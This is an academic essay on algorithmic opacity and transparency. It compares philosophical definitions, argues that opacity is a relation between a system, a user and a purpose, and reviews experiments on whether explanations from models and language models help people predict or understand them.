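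On Vaassen's definitions, any increase in transparency is a decrease in opacity. If we could express transparency as a number τ between 0 and 1, opacity would be 1 − τ. He offers no such scale, and his remarks suggest it would be hard to construct. A person may understand some outcomes and not others, or know only some of the causes of a single outcome. More information doesn't always help, because too much may confuse the audience. An explanation can also be true but useless, such as telling a job applicant that she received a rejection letter because she applied.

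Vaassen defines opacity and transparency as opposites, but they concern a person's grasp of causal explanations rather than access to the system's workings. A cause can affect the outcome however the system encodes it. Suppose the officer enters an application and the network gives it a score of 0.84. She enters it again without the missed payment, and the score rises to 0.93. She now grasps a causal explanation of the refusal, so the network has become more transparent in Vaassen's sense, though she has not gained access to any of its weights. His definition suits his argument that opaque decisions threaten people's autonomy by hiding from them what they could do to get a different result.

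### Input, procedure and output

Two papers in epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, treat opacity as all or nothing. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2022), in *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*, start from Humphreys's definition. They decide which elements of an algorithm are relevant by using a textbook description, on which an algorithm takes an input and produces an output by some procedure. They count an algorithm as opaque to an agent at a time if the agent lacks justification for its input, its procedure or its output.

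They illustrate the three gaps with a neural network for recognising faces. The user may not know which images the developers trained it on, which is input opacity. She may not know what goes on in the hidden layers, for instance because she has never heard of a convolution, the operation that many of these layers perform. Or the network may output that two photographs show different people when she knows they show the same person, which Kubyshkina and Petrolo call output opacity.

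To express this in logic, they represent an agent's situation by a set of possible worlds and treat each piece of her evidence as a subset of those worlds. Kφ means that the agent knows the input φ: it is present in every world. □φ means that she has evidence for the procedure φ: at least one piece of her evidence contains only worlds in which the procedure is present. Bφ means that she believes the output φ: it is true in all the worlds that remain when she combines as much of her evidence as fits together. With φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ for the input, procedure and output of the same algorithm, the definitions are:

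- Opaque: ¬Kφ₁ ∨ ¬□φ₂ ∨ ¬Bφ₃
- Transparent: Kφ₁ ∧ □φ₂ ∧ Bφ₃

In one model with four worlds, the agent doesn't know the input because it is absent from one of them. One piece of her evidence consists of three worlds that all contain the procedure, and the output is true in all four worlds. She has what she needs for the procedure and the output, but the algorithm is still opaque to her.

Opacity and transparency are contradictories here, as in Humphreys's definition. The paper doesn't single out full opacity, which would be a third formula, ¬Kφ₁ ∧ ¬□φ₂ ∧ ¬Bφ₃. The condition that the user believe the output is less convincing. Suppose a loan officer knows every row of the points table but doesn't believe its output, because she has dealt with the applicant for years and is sure the loan will be repaid. On this definition the table is opaque to her, but it seems more accurate to say that she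 understands it and disagrees with it.

In *A logical approach to algorithmic opacity*, a sequel about classifiers (systems that sort cases into categories), Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero (2023) describe their earlier account of justification for inputs and outputs as too idealised. They weaken its conditions by replacing K with ¬K¬ and B with ¬B¬, which are duals in the logician's strict sense. The agent no longer has to know how the classifier's features apply to the input, only to consider the correct match possible. She also no longer has to believe the output, as long as she doesn't disbelieve it. The condition on the procedure is still demanding because, for any possible input, she needs evidence of a process that evaluates it.

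Their example is a classifier that identifies photographs of dogs by head shape, nose shape and whisker length. A user gives it a photograph of a cat whose head matches the dogs in the training set but whose nose and whiskers do not. If she is convinced that no cat's head could match a dog's, she lacks justification for the input. If she has evidence of how the classifier deals with this cat but not of how it would deal with a wolf, she lacks justification for the procedure. If the classifier labels the cat a dog, she disbelieves the output.

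The weaker conditions are too easy to meet, since an agent can satisfy two of the three formulas through ignorance. Someone who has never thought about the classifier's features cannot rule out the correct match, and someone with no opinion about the result doesn't disbelieve it. Petrolo and colleagues plainly intend the agent to have considered the features, however.

There is also a mistake in the quantifiers. For a classifier to be transparent, the agent must have all three justifications, and those for input and output must cover every data point. But the formula for opacity requires that, for every data point, at least one justification be missing. Suppose an officer who understands the procedure completely scores two applicants, then accepts one result and disbelieves the other. The classifier isn't transparent to her, because she lacks justification for one output, and it isn't opaque,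 because she has all three justifications for the other applicant. Read literally, the two definitions are therefore contraries, not contradictories. The problem doesn't show up in the cat example because it has only one photograph. If the formula for opacity began "for at least one data point", the definitions would be contradictories again.

### Disclosure without access

Suppose the bank gives the loan officer the file of 4,480 weights. The bank has disclosed what she was missing, but she still can't say what the weights do, so she has no more access than before. Disclosure isn't necessary for access either. After seeing several hundred applications, an officer may work out an approval threshold that nobody has told her about.

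But many people use "transparency" to mean disclosure. Andrada, Clowes and Smart call this "information transparency" in *Varieties of Transparency*, and say it is usually meant to help people judge whether a system is fair, safe, trustworthy or lawful. The opposite of transparency in this sense is secrecy, not access opacity, since a network with published weights can be both transparent and access-opaque to the same person.

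Secrecy and access opacity come closest in what *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls shallow opacity, where users lack a justification only because some party in power has decided not to give them one, though it could find one if it wanted. The points table in the locked drawer is an example. Once the bank opens the drawer, an applicant who can add and subtract has access to the table.

Andrada and colleagues place information transparency under a wider heading, reflective transparency, which is the ability to see *into* a technology. Reflective transparency also covers a system's material side, such as the energy it uses and the labour that goes into it, and its effects on its users. For example, a driver who relies on satellite navigation may not notice that her ability to find her way is changing. Not all of this has a counterpart in access opacity. An officer who doesn't know how much electricity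 the training run consumed lacks some material transparency, but she doesn't need that figure to explain, predict or control a loan decision. The figure would be a relevant element for someone who wanted to predict the bank's energy bill.

### Tools that users stop noticing

In the philosophy of technology, "transparent" has another meaning that is almost the reverse. A tool is transparent in this sense when its user sees through it and attends only to the task, as a practised writer attends to the sentence and not to the word processor. Andrada and colleagues call this transparency-in-use. It requires skill in operating the device and in reading the information it displays.

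They quote the philosopher Michael Wheeler, who pointed out that each kind of transparency can occur without the other. An engineer may understand exactly how a broken device works even though it constantly gets in her way, and a device may work smoothly even though its inner workings are impenetrable. Andrada and colleagues describe four combinations. To an average user, the algorithm that selects posts on Facebook is highly transparent in use, but its workings are almost entirely hidden. Some industrial decision-support systems are probably the opposite, awkward to use but open to inspection. A system may also have a degree of both kinds of transparency, or little of either, and a system with little of either is hard to control when it goes wrong.

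After two years at the same screen, the loan officer may enter an application and read the score without noticing the program. The network has then become transparent in use, but she still has access to only three of the five elements. So the dual of access opacity must be transparency in the sense of seeing into a system, not transparency-in-use.

Andrada and colleagues doubt that a technology can have high degrees of both kinds at the same time, because seeing into it takes conscious attention and seeing through it requires that attention to be elsewhere. Their example is a navigation app, which should not distract a driver on the road but can show her how it chose the route while she is planning the journey. The conflict is weaker for epistemic access, because a user keeps her access to an element when she stops thinking about it. A data scientist who built the scoring screen can use it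 absent-mindedly and still answer any question about how it works.

### Difficulties that remain when no element is missing

A definition based on missing elements may also leave out some of what scientists mean when they complain of opacity. In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) had already argued that the definitions of Humphreys and of Durán and Formanek are too narrow for computer simulations. According to Greif, Beisbart considered a process opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

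Beisbart (2026) extends the argument to machine learning in a later chapter, *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* He collects statements by working scientists and commentators and finds that they describe difficulties in reaching particular goals, such as predicting a model's outputs accurately. He compares these difficulties to symptoms of a disease and asks whether opacity in Humphreys's sense is the right diagnosis. He concludes that this kind of opacity applies to some forms of machine learning and causes some of the difficulties. Another cause is that researchers lack informative higher-level descriptions of the models. Beisbart thinks the word "opacity" could be clarified by using it either as an umbrella term for all the difficulties or as the name of one specific problem that does much to explain them.

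If we use "opacity" as the umbrella term, its opposite is the absence of all these difficulties, and full access to the relevant elements may not be enough for that. The relevant elements are those that a user *must* know about, but knowing them all may not enable her to explain, predict or control the system. With the narrower use, full transparency and access opacity remain contradictories, but we can no longer assume that a user with full transparency will understand the system. The narrower use is better for access opacity, which Facchini and Termine introduced as one kind of opacity among several.

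A defender of Humphreys could reply that a missing higher-level description is itself a missing element. Suppose a group of neurons in the bank's network jointly responds to signs of unstable employment, and the data scientist hasn't discovered this group. If she needs to know about it to explain the network's decisions, it is a relevant element she lacks access to, and Humphreys's definition covers the case. But the network may contain no such groups. In that case, she may have access to every relevant element and still be unable to explain why the bank refused the loan.

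## Whether opacity belongs to the system or to its relation with a user

The definition of access opacity mentions a user, but that alone doesn't make opacity a relation. We could define a number as "even for a person" if that person gets no remainder when dividing it by two. Everyone who divides correctly gets the same result, so we can simply call the number even. If access opacity were like this, its definition wouldn't need to mention a user, and the received view would be essentially right.

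Write O(s, u, p) for "system s is opaque to user u for purpose p", at some given time. The user and the purpose are idle if, for any system, the answer stays the same whichever user and purpose we put in. The relational argument is meant to show that they are not idle:

1. A system is opaque to a user for a purpose if and only if the user lacks access to at least one element that is relevant to that purpose.
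2. Which elements are relevant depends on the purpose.
3. Which elements a user has access to depends on the user's capacities, and on what other people have disclosed.
4. For at least one system, one user has access to every relevant element and another user does not.
5. So the same system can be transparent to one user and opaque to another at the same time, and opacity is not a property of the system alone.

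The fourth step matters most, because purposes and capacities could vary without ever changing whether a system is opaque. One pair of users is enough to establish this step. Suppose two loan officers use the bank's points table to tell applicants their scores in advance. One knows that only each full €10,000 of income counts. The other is new and thinks parts of €10,000 count too, so she expects nearly four points for an income of €19,999, when the correct number is two. The table is transparent to her colleague and opaque to her, although they have the same purpose.

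The new officer would deny this because she mistakenly believes she understands the table. Opacity depends on who the user is, but not on whether she thinks she understands.

### One network and four users

The four people who deal with the bank's neural network have different purposes and different access to it. The applicant's refusal letter lists the five features but not her score or the threshold. The auditor has the weights and the scoring program, but the bank's summary of the training sample doesn't mention that the sample excludes everyone the bank refused.

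| Element | Applicant: what to change before reapplying | Loan officer: explain decisions, spot odd scores | Data scientist: notice when predictions go wrong | Auditor: look for unfair treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input format | Not needed | Lacks | Has | Has |
| List of features | Has | Has | Has | Has |
| How the features combine | Lacks | Lacks | Not needed | Lacks |
| Approval threshold | Lacks | Has | Has | Has |
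| Origin of the training data | Not needed | Has | Has | Lacks |

The network is transparent to the data scientist and opaque to the other three. She notices that predictions have gone wrong by comparing the scores with what borrowers later do. She needs to know the threshold because the bank only sees repayments from people it approved, and she needs to know where the data came from because new applicants may differ from the earlier ones. She doesn't need to know what any of the 4,480 weights contributes to see that people with high scores have started to default.

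None of the four knows how the features combine, so a defender of the received view could object that "not needed" only hides the problem. This gap is a good reason to call the network hard to understand, but whether it makes the network opaque to somebody depends on what they are trying to do. If the bank asks the data scientist to repair the network instead of just monitoring it, she has to know how the features combine. The network then becomes opaque to her, although neither she nor the network has changed.

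The purpose can also change in the other direction. To enter an application correctly, a user only needs to know that the screen accepts whole euros and whole years. The loan officer knows this from two years of typing in applications. She doesn't know that the program then rescales each figure, but she doesn't need to, because the rescaling is automatic. So for data entry the network is transparent to her. The auditor has worked only with files in which every feature lies between 0 and 1. At the officer's screen, she might type 0.2 for an income of €40,000, and the program would treat it as 20 cents. For this purpose the network is opaque to the auditor, even though she knows far more about statistics than the officer does.

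### Roles, and the questions that go with them

Facchini and Termine support the relational view with two cases from science. They report that researchers in the computational neuroscience of human vision regard deep neural networks as more transparent than rule-based models. The networks simulate high-level visual processes and help explain how a somewhat brain-like architecture without symbols could carry them out. In their second case, a decision tree and a deep network are equally opaque to a molecular biologist studying a disease.

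One of these cases reverses the usual ranking of models and the other removes it, which counts against the view that the ranking holds in every context. However, both concern what people can learn from a model about a brain or a disease, so they are cases of link opacity. A neuroscientist may prefer the network and still be unable to say what most of its weights contribute. The example of the loan officer and the auditor is better evidence about access opacity, even though the bank is hypothetical.

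Facchini and Termine also suggest why so many researchers in explainable AI treat opacity as intrinsic. Most of them are computer scientists, who usually want to understand a system's internal workings and check its reliability, both of which are easier with a small symbolic model. If everyone who classifies models as opaque or transparent has similar training and a similar purpose, the classification will seem to depend on the models alone. This explanation of why the view is so common is a conjecture.

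The philosopher Carlos Zednik, in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, works out in more detail what different people need to know. He uses a system that assesses the risk of loans, an example he takes from Tomsett and colleagues (2018), who distinguished six roles that people can have in relation to a machine-learning system. For Zednik, each role requires knowledge of different relevant elements:

| Role | In the loan example | What this person must know | Kind of question |
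|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Teller who enters the data | The type of each input, and which output to pass on | What |
| Executor | Back-office employee who decides | That an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk | Why |
| Decision-subject | Applicant | The factors that contributed to the decision | Why |
| Data-subject | Earlier borrower | Which personal data the sample contains | Why |
| Examiner | Regulator or lawyer | Whether the system links a foreign birthplace to high risk | Why |
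| Creator | Software engineer | The variables that lie between inputs and outputs | How |

Small gaps in knowledge can stop someone from doing their job. A teller who enters a date of birth with the day first, when the system expects the year first, will get a meaningless result. An executor also has to know what the output measures, as well as its value. In Zednik's example a high number counts against the borrower, whereas in our bank's network it means that the borrower will probably repay. Someone who moved from one bank to the other without knowing this would approve the wrong people. The teller is a clear counterexample to the view, held by some commentators Zednik mentions, that opacity can prevent only a system's creators from fulfilling their role.

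The three kinds of question come from David Marr, who studied vision and proposed that scientists explain a cognitive system at several levels. Answering a what-question means describing the function f that maps the system's input states to its output states. Answering a why-question means identifying a regularity f′ in the world, such as a connection between income and repayment, and showing that f follows it. How-questions concern the process that carries out f. Zednik illustrates the distinction with a well-known but probably apocryphal story about a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. It sorted the photographs correctly, but the friendly tanks had all stood in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network had learned to detect the weather. A user who knew only f would have been satisfied with the network, but an officer who has to decide whether to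 fire needs to know f′.

Zednik concludes that many people make a system transparent by looking at its environment rather than inside it. This goes beyond access opacity, since a connection between clouds and enemy tanks isn't part of the network. We can bring it closer to the definition by counting the regularity a model follows as a feature of the model, as the auditor does when she asks whether the bank's network has learned to disadvantage some group.

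He sets aside differences between people who have the same role, although he accepts that background knowledge, training and preferences affect which explanations a person can use. On his account, the two officers who disagree about an income of €19,999 count as the same kind of user. Differences in role are enough to show that opacity is relational, but opacity can also depend on differences between people in the same role.

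### Opacity that no user can overcome

In all these examples, someone with more information or skill would have had access to the missing element. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that this isn't always so. He says that some opacity in simulations and machine learning neither arises from the limits of the people involved nor varies with them, so those limits can't explain it. He calls such cases agent-neutral and agent-independent. He objects that earlier accounts always look for the cause in the agent, whether in missing technical skill, a failure to follow best practice, or, for Humphreys, the agent's nature.

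We can easily construct a case that seems to fit. Suppose the bank has destroyed the application forms for its 20,000 loans and nobody kept copies. An auditor who wants to know whether the recorded incomes were correct can't find out, even with more training or a faster computer. Her ignorance is due to the missing forms rather than her own limits.

But Alvarado's claims are about what causes opacity and what would remove it, so they are compatible with opacity being a relation. Nobody can lift a 400-kilogram crate alone, however much they exercise, and the crate's weight explains this better than any fact about the person. Being too heavy to lift is still a relation between the crate and whoever is lifting, since a forklift can lift it. Likewise, a clerk who checked the forms before the bank destroyed them may still know that the incomes were correct.

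This reply has a limit. If an element were inaccessible to every possible user at every time, we could call it inaccessible without mentioning a user. Only the purpose would still matter, because it would determine whether the element was relevant. For example, a program with 300 yes-or-no branches has 2³⁰⁰ possible paths, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe, so no finite being could test them all.

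A tester may not need to test them all. If the branches don't affect one another, a tester who knows this can check both outcomes of each branch with at most 600 tests. Durán and Formanek compare epistemic opacity to an old worry about mathematics, which relies on infinite sets although no human mind can be acquainted with every natural number. Mathematicians can still prove things about all the natural numbers, such as that there is no largest prime, without checking each one. In both cases, the impossible task matters only to someone who has no other way to reach the result.

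Essential opacity, which users cannot overcome given the kind of being they are, is also a relation to a user, even if all human beings share the limits that prevent them from checking the nine billion multiplications in the bank's training run. "Opaque to every human" means that for every u, if u is human, then O(s, u, p), which is a generalisation about that relation. A computer that performs a billion multiplications a second could repeat the bank's multiplications in nine seconds, though whether it would thereby know anything is a further question.

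Greif makes the same point without the symbols, treating opacity as essential precisely to the extent that an agent has no realistic means of getting past a given set of constraints. On this reading, the phrase "given the nature of X" in Humphreys's definition doesn't make essential opacity a fact about the process alone, or something that holds in every logically possible world.

We can still turn the relation into a label for systems. "Poisonous" usually means poisonous to people, so we rarely call chocolate poisonous, even though it is poisonous to dogs. Similarly, we could call a system "human-opaque" if it is opaque to every human being for some agreed purpose. The label would be convenient among people who share that purpose, but it would mislead anyone who took it to cover other purposes. For example, a network may be opaque to everyone trying to check its training but transparent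 to people entering applications.

Some authors distinguish opacity that belongs to the system from opacity that belongs to the user. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* ties opacity to both, and describes people who are competent to understand a machine in principle but can't go through all its connections in practice. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* calls opacity "perspectival" if it arises only for some users, and contrasts this with opacity from the complexity of a computation, which it says affects all users equally. "Equally" is too strong, because although the complexity of the bank's network stops everyone from learning what all its weights contribute, the data scientist can do much more with the weights than the applicant can. Both kinds of opacity are relations between a system and its users, and they differ in how many users they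 affect.

### Full access to a process that nobody can anticipate

Stein and Raidl go further than Alvarado by identifying the features of the system responsible for learning opacity: the sensitivity, feedback and dependence on data that they find in training. They conclude that this opacity is not due to lack of access or cognitive limits.

They introduce sensitivity with a formula that biologists use for the size of a population from one generation to the next, xₙ₊₁ = rxₙ(1 − xₙ). With r = 4, a starting value of 0.51 gives about 0.530 at the tenth step, while 0.52 gives about 0.996. All ten steps are open to view and anyone can carry them out, but the result is hard to predict.

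Training a network can be just as hard to anticipate. Stein and Raidl cite a 2015 experiment by Kaiming He and colleagues, who started the same network with weights from two random distributions that differed in a single parameter. Training converged on a solution with only one of them. In another study they cite, the choice of starting distribution changed the error on test data by as much as 12 per cent. Small changes to the training sample can matter too. Researchers altered one training image so slightly that people could not see the difference, and the retrained network reversed its predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

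These results show that a person can have the code, the data and all the settings and still not foresee what training will do, but they don't show that the user is irrelevant. Stein and Raidl explain much of learning opacity as a lack of pragmatic understanding, which a scientist has if she can recognise the characteristic consequences of a set-up without exact calculation and can intervene successfully. Such understanding is always something a particular person has or lacks. A developer who has read about the 2015 experiment can predict that training will fail from one of the two starting points. The dynamics of the network haven't changed, but they are a little less opaque to her.

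The condition "without exact calculation" also suits a user for whom exact calculation is slow. A being that could run the whole training process in its head in a second would seldom need to anticipate the outcome. But it might still have no general explanation of why one starting point leads to a better network than another, so some of the opacity could remain even if the user's capacities improved greatly.

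Stein and Raidl are therefore right that the difficulty comes largely from the training process. This is a reason to doubt that more disclosure or better education would cure all opacity. But cognitive limits also play a part, since the same features of training would cause less trouble for a user who could calculate faster or had a better theory.

In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) uses "standard opacity" for cases where neither the experts nor the people affected know how a system arrives at its output. Deep opacity is worse, because even an expert's best efforts could not remove it. His main example is the question of what information someone could extract from a dataset. Suppose the bank publishes its loan records without names. If only one borrower earned €190,000 and had been in the same job for 31 years, a neighbour who knows both facts can find that borrower's record and see how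 many payments she missed. The bank can't rule this out in advance for all 20,000 borrowers, because it depends on what other people know, which other data they have and which methods they will invent.

Müller himself sets out to explain opacity as a property of the relation between a person and a system, and complains that discussions of black boxes neglect to whom a system is opaque and to what extent. Deep opacity looks absolute because he claims that it remains "under ideal conditions and with perfect expert knowledge". But this perfect knowledge doesn't include future methods or other people's data. An expert in 2040 will be able to say which methods for identifying people had appeared by 2035, so at least this part of the opacity is relative to a time. Much of what the expert lacks is also missing from the bank's records, because other people know it or have it on file. Deep opacity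 is therefore wider than access opacity, which concerns elements of the system itself.

### Which factor explains more

Even if opacity is a relation between a system and a user, it depends partly on the system. The network has 4,480 weights and 4,096 routes from income to output whether or not anyone studies them. These, together with the limits of a user's memory and time, determine how much that user can find out.

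Beisbart treats the opacity of a method as its disposition to resist knowledge and understanding, and measures it by how difficult humans find it to know and understand the method. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and its structure explains why. Similarly, the size and format of a network could make it opaque before anyone has tried to understand it. One advantage of this view is that we can compare methods without naming a user each time.

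The difficulty is still a difficulty for someone, however. Speaking of "humans" in general works well as long as people differ much less than the methods do. That condition holds for checking nine billion multiplications, which nobody can do, but not for finding out the approval threshold, which the loan officer already knows and the applicant cannot look up.

Whether the system or the user explains more of a difference in opacity also depends on what we compare. Suppose the loan officer has both the points table and the file of weights, and can explain a decision from the table but not from the file. Because she is the same user in both cases, the difference must come from the size and format of the two models. If the bank keeps the table in a drawer that only staff can open, the same table is transparent to her but opaque to the applicant, because she can see it and the applicant can't.

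Alvarado, and Stein and Raidl, concentrate on cases in which replacing one expert with another would make little difference, so they naturally find the causes of opacity in the system. Zednik, and Facchini and Termine, compare people with different jobs and backgrounds, and find the causes in those differences. The two explanations are compatible because the first addresses why a system is opaque even to experts, and the second why it is more opaque to some people than to others.

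Researchers also disagree about how much of the opacity of learning a better theory could remove, which no definition can settle. Stein and Raidl say that the search for ways to reduce opacity, other than building interpretable algorithms from the start, "might be a pipe dream". But they suggest that researchers could borrow methods from the study of complex natural systems to look for a coarser level at which to describe training. Such a description would make training more transparent to the people who learned to use it, even though every weight would change exactly as it does now.

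## Which user capacities matter, and what experiments show

Information about a system gives a user access to its elements only if she can use that information. Her ability to do so depends on five capacities: knowledge of machine learning, knowledge of the subject area, skill with analysis tools, working memory and time.

### Five capacities and their limits

Knowledge of machine learning helps a user understand the input format and the origin of the training data. Someone who has trained neural networks expects the inputs to be rescaled and asks whether the sample includes people the bank refused. This knowledge doesn't reveal a threshold the bank keeps secret or the role of a particular weight.

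Knowledge of the subject area helps with other elements. A loan officer may remember that the bank lent very cautiously during a recession, so the sample contains few borrowers with unstable jobs. The files don't record this. She can also recognize a strange application, and so knows when to doubt a score. But even after 20 years of lending, she won't know the routes by which income affects the network's output.

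An auditor who is good with analysis tools can partly make up for being unable to read the weights by running the scoring program on invented applicants. Ten values for each of the five features give 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations, which a program that scores 1,000 applicants a second can process in 100 seconds. She may find that a missed payment lowers the score most for people with low incomes, although she can't say what any weight contributes. She also can't learn from these tests who is missing from the training data. An applicant with the same skills but only a refusal letter can't run the tests, because he doesn't have access to the program.

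Working memory limits how much a person can consider at once. This makes it much harder to understand how the features combine, but hardly affects understanding of the approval threshold, which is a single number. Paper and spreadsheets can store the numbers, but a person still has to see a pattern in them.

With more time, a user can check more loan records, try more invented applicants or learn some statistics, but they cannot recover application forms that the bank has destroyed.

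### How many steps a person must carry out

Counting steps is the easiest way to compare the demands on time and memory. For one applicant, we count each arithmetic operation and each comparison as one step.

A clerk using the bank's points table needs 12 steps. He divides the income by €10,000 and the debt by €2,000, dropping the remainders (2 steps). He then multiplies five numbers by their points (5), adds up the results (4) and compares the total with 12 (1).

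Suppose the bank also has a decision tree with ten levels of tests. The clerk makes one comparison at each level, so he needs ten steps.

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) includes a worksheet for working through a small network by hand. It leads people with no training beyond arithmetic through two layers of three neurons, though the accompanying text describes only one such layer. With the bank's five features as inputs, each neuron in the first layer takes 5 multiplications, 4 additions, 1 addition of a constant and 1 comparison, because the neuron passes on zero if its total is negative. The three neurons together take 33 steps. Each neuron in the second layer has three inputs and takes 7 steps, or 21 for the layer. The output takes 6 steps to add up, 4 to turn into a number between 0 and 1, and 1 to compare with the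 threshold. The whole calculation takes 33 + 21 + 11 = 65 steps.

The same method gives the figures for the bank's real network, which has two layers of 64 neurons. The third column shows how many steps the clerk must redo to find out what would have happened with one fewer missed payment. The last column shows the most intermediate results he must remember at once if he has the inputs and weights on paper but can't write anything down.

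| Model | Steps for one applicant | Steps to redo after one change | Results to remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points table | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Decision tree, ten levels | 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 |
| Small network | 65 | 41 | 6 |
| The bank's network | 9,093 | 8,581 | 128 |

In the points table, the clerk adds six points to the old total and compares the result with 12. In the small network, changing one feature alters all three neurons in the first layer, so he has to recalculate everything after them.

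The tree takes fewer steps than the points table, but the step count measures only the work of following one case, so it doesn't show that the tree is easier to know as a whole. A tree with ten levels can contain 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 tests, and the clerk uses only ten of them for this applicant. An auditor who wants to know how the tree treats everybody may need all of them, whereas the points table has only five rows.

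The effort of simulating a model also depends on who or what simulates it. Slack and colleagues counted the operations a computer performs, including looking up each value and checking whether it has reached the end of a branch. In their example, the same decision tree took 17 operations for an input that ended at the fifth level and 32 for one that ended at the tenth, so the effort can nearly double from one input to another.

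### How researchers measure access

Experimenters usually test something that access should make possible, such as predicting what the system will do. They seldom ask people to locate an element and state its role.

In a test of simulatability, a person gets an input and has to work out the model's output. When the output is a number, the error is |m − u|, where m is the model's prediction and u is the person's guess. If a loan officer expects an applicant to get 12 points and the table gives 10, her error is 2.

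A "what if" question asks how a small change to the input would affect an output the person already knows. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score from a program. The lawyer may want to check that the score is correct, which is a matter of simulatability, and to argue about how much the score would change if a fact about the client were slightly different.

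Researchers can also choose a case that the model gets wrong and see whether people notice. They compare the model's prediction with each person's own estimate of the right answer. A small difference is good if the model is right, but a large one may be good if it is wrong. Participants need to know about the world as well as the model to do well on this test. For example, they can't spot a mistaken price without some idea of what things cost.

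People can do well on these tests without access to the relevant elements. If a bank approves nine applicants in ten, somebody who always answers "approve" will predict 90 per cent of its decisions. There are two common ways to deal with this. Slack and colleagues chose their inputs so that guessing would give 50 per cent correct answers, and so would assuming that a small change made no difference. Other researchers measure how much an explanation adds:

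gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Even a real gain may come from following instructions rather than understanding. A clerk with the worksheet for the small network can calculate its output correctly without being able to say what any neuron contributes. "What if" questions are harder to answer by following instructions, unless people can rerun the whole calculation.

Many studies only ask participants whether they understand a system. The answers show how people feel about the system, but people can believe they understand it when they don't. The new loan officer who thought that parts of €10,000 counted would have said that she understood the points table.

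### Explanations from language models

Language models can generate explanations of their reasoning in ordinary sentences, so their users may seem to need little technical skill. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether such explanations help people predict a model's answers.

Hong and Roth used yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning from general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Their 28 volunteers saw a question with the answer from GPT-4, a model released in 2023, and predicted how it would answer a related question. They then predicted again with GPT-4's explanation in view. Hong and Roth told them to predict the model's answer, not give their own. The follow-up questions were produced in seven ways. Language models wrote some of them, and others came from specific changes, such as replacing "all"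 with "some".

With the explanations, the accuracy of the volunteers' predictions rose only slightly, from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, but their average confidence rose considerably, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The gain varied with the kind of question. With the explanation, accuracy rose by six percentage points when the follow-up added background facts, but fell by two when GPT-3.5 had written the follow-up. When the follow-up reversed an assumption in the original question, people were right 36 per cent of the time without the explanation and 40 per cent with it, both below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

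The volunteers also wrote down their reasons. Explanations tended to help when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. One participant could work out how the model would answer a question about who is guaranteed lunch after reading that a US programme provides free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students. But a plausible detail could mislead. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and one participant concluded from it that the model would answer that police officers' work is dangerous. Hong and Roth present this as a case of an explanation turning a correct prediction into a wrong one.

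Hong and Roth acknowledge that their sample is too small to measure small effects well. Every participant also saw the explanations second, so practice may account for part of the gain. Hong and Roth don't claim that the explanations describe how GPT-4 reached its answers. An explanation may help a user predict a model without giving her access to the elements that produced the answer.

Experiments with people are slow, so some researchers use a second model to make the predictions instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) estimates how useful explanations are to people by how much an "agent model" improves when trained with them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that the explanations of every language model it evaluated helped a separate model predict the first model's responses to changed inputs.

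These gains may not carry over to people. Hong and Roth also gave their task to two language models as judges. On average, explanations improved the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15, compared with two points for people. On the questions that the volunteers answered, a model's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, when random guessing would match half the time. A model that gains so much more than people do from the same kind of help is a poor stand-in for a human user.

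A language model can also be used to explain another system. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) studied this with 128 participants and seven charts of the kind data scientists use to explain models. One chart showed which features mattered most in a credit-risk model, and another coloured the part of a circuit board that a program had classified as defective. Participants went through all seven charts twice, once without an explanation and once with one that GPT-5.6 Sol had written from the chart image and some background on the model being explained. After each chart, they rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood how the model worked and how much they trusted its prediction.

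The explanations raised the average rating for understanding from 3.61 to 3.96, and for trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Ratings rose for all seven charts, and rose most among participants who had the least experience with such tools. We would expect this if the text made up for a lack of skill in reading the charts. The chart with the lowest ratings for understanding uses position and colour to show the importance, direction, size and frequency of each feature's effects at once.

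Truss and colleagues never checked whether participants' understanding was correct, and Hong and Roth's study shows that confidence can rise a lot with little change in accuracy. Participants could also see which version came with help, and may have rated it higher for that reason. The text for the circuit board told them that such coloured images had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82 to 93 per cent, which gave them a reason to trust the system without explaining how the model works. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed every attention and honesty check. Almost 60 per cent said they used explanation tools at least weekly, so many may not have been the inexperienced users the study was meant to help.

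The figures for the inspectors come from an earlier study, one of the few Truss and colleagues found in which domain experts used explanations for real tasks. The inspectors knew what a sound circuit board looks like, so a coloured patch showed them where to apply that knowledge, and they didn't need to know how the program had learned to colour it.

### Earlier experiments with simple models

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 laypeople predicted the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some participants saw a version with two features and others a version with eight. Within each group, some saw how much each feature added to the price (the clear model), and others saw only the features and the predicted price (the black box). The researchers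 chose the apartments and rounded the prices so that every version gave the same predictions, with one exception among the test cases. Differences in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

The clear model with two features was the easiest to simulate, as the researchers had expected. But people didn't follow it more closely than the black box with eight features, even though they would have made better predictions for ordinary apartments by accepting the model's.

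The researchers also included an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see this figure were worse at correcting the mistake than people who saw only the black box. A second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

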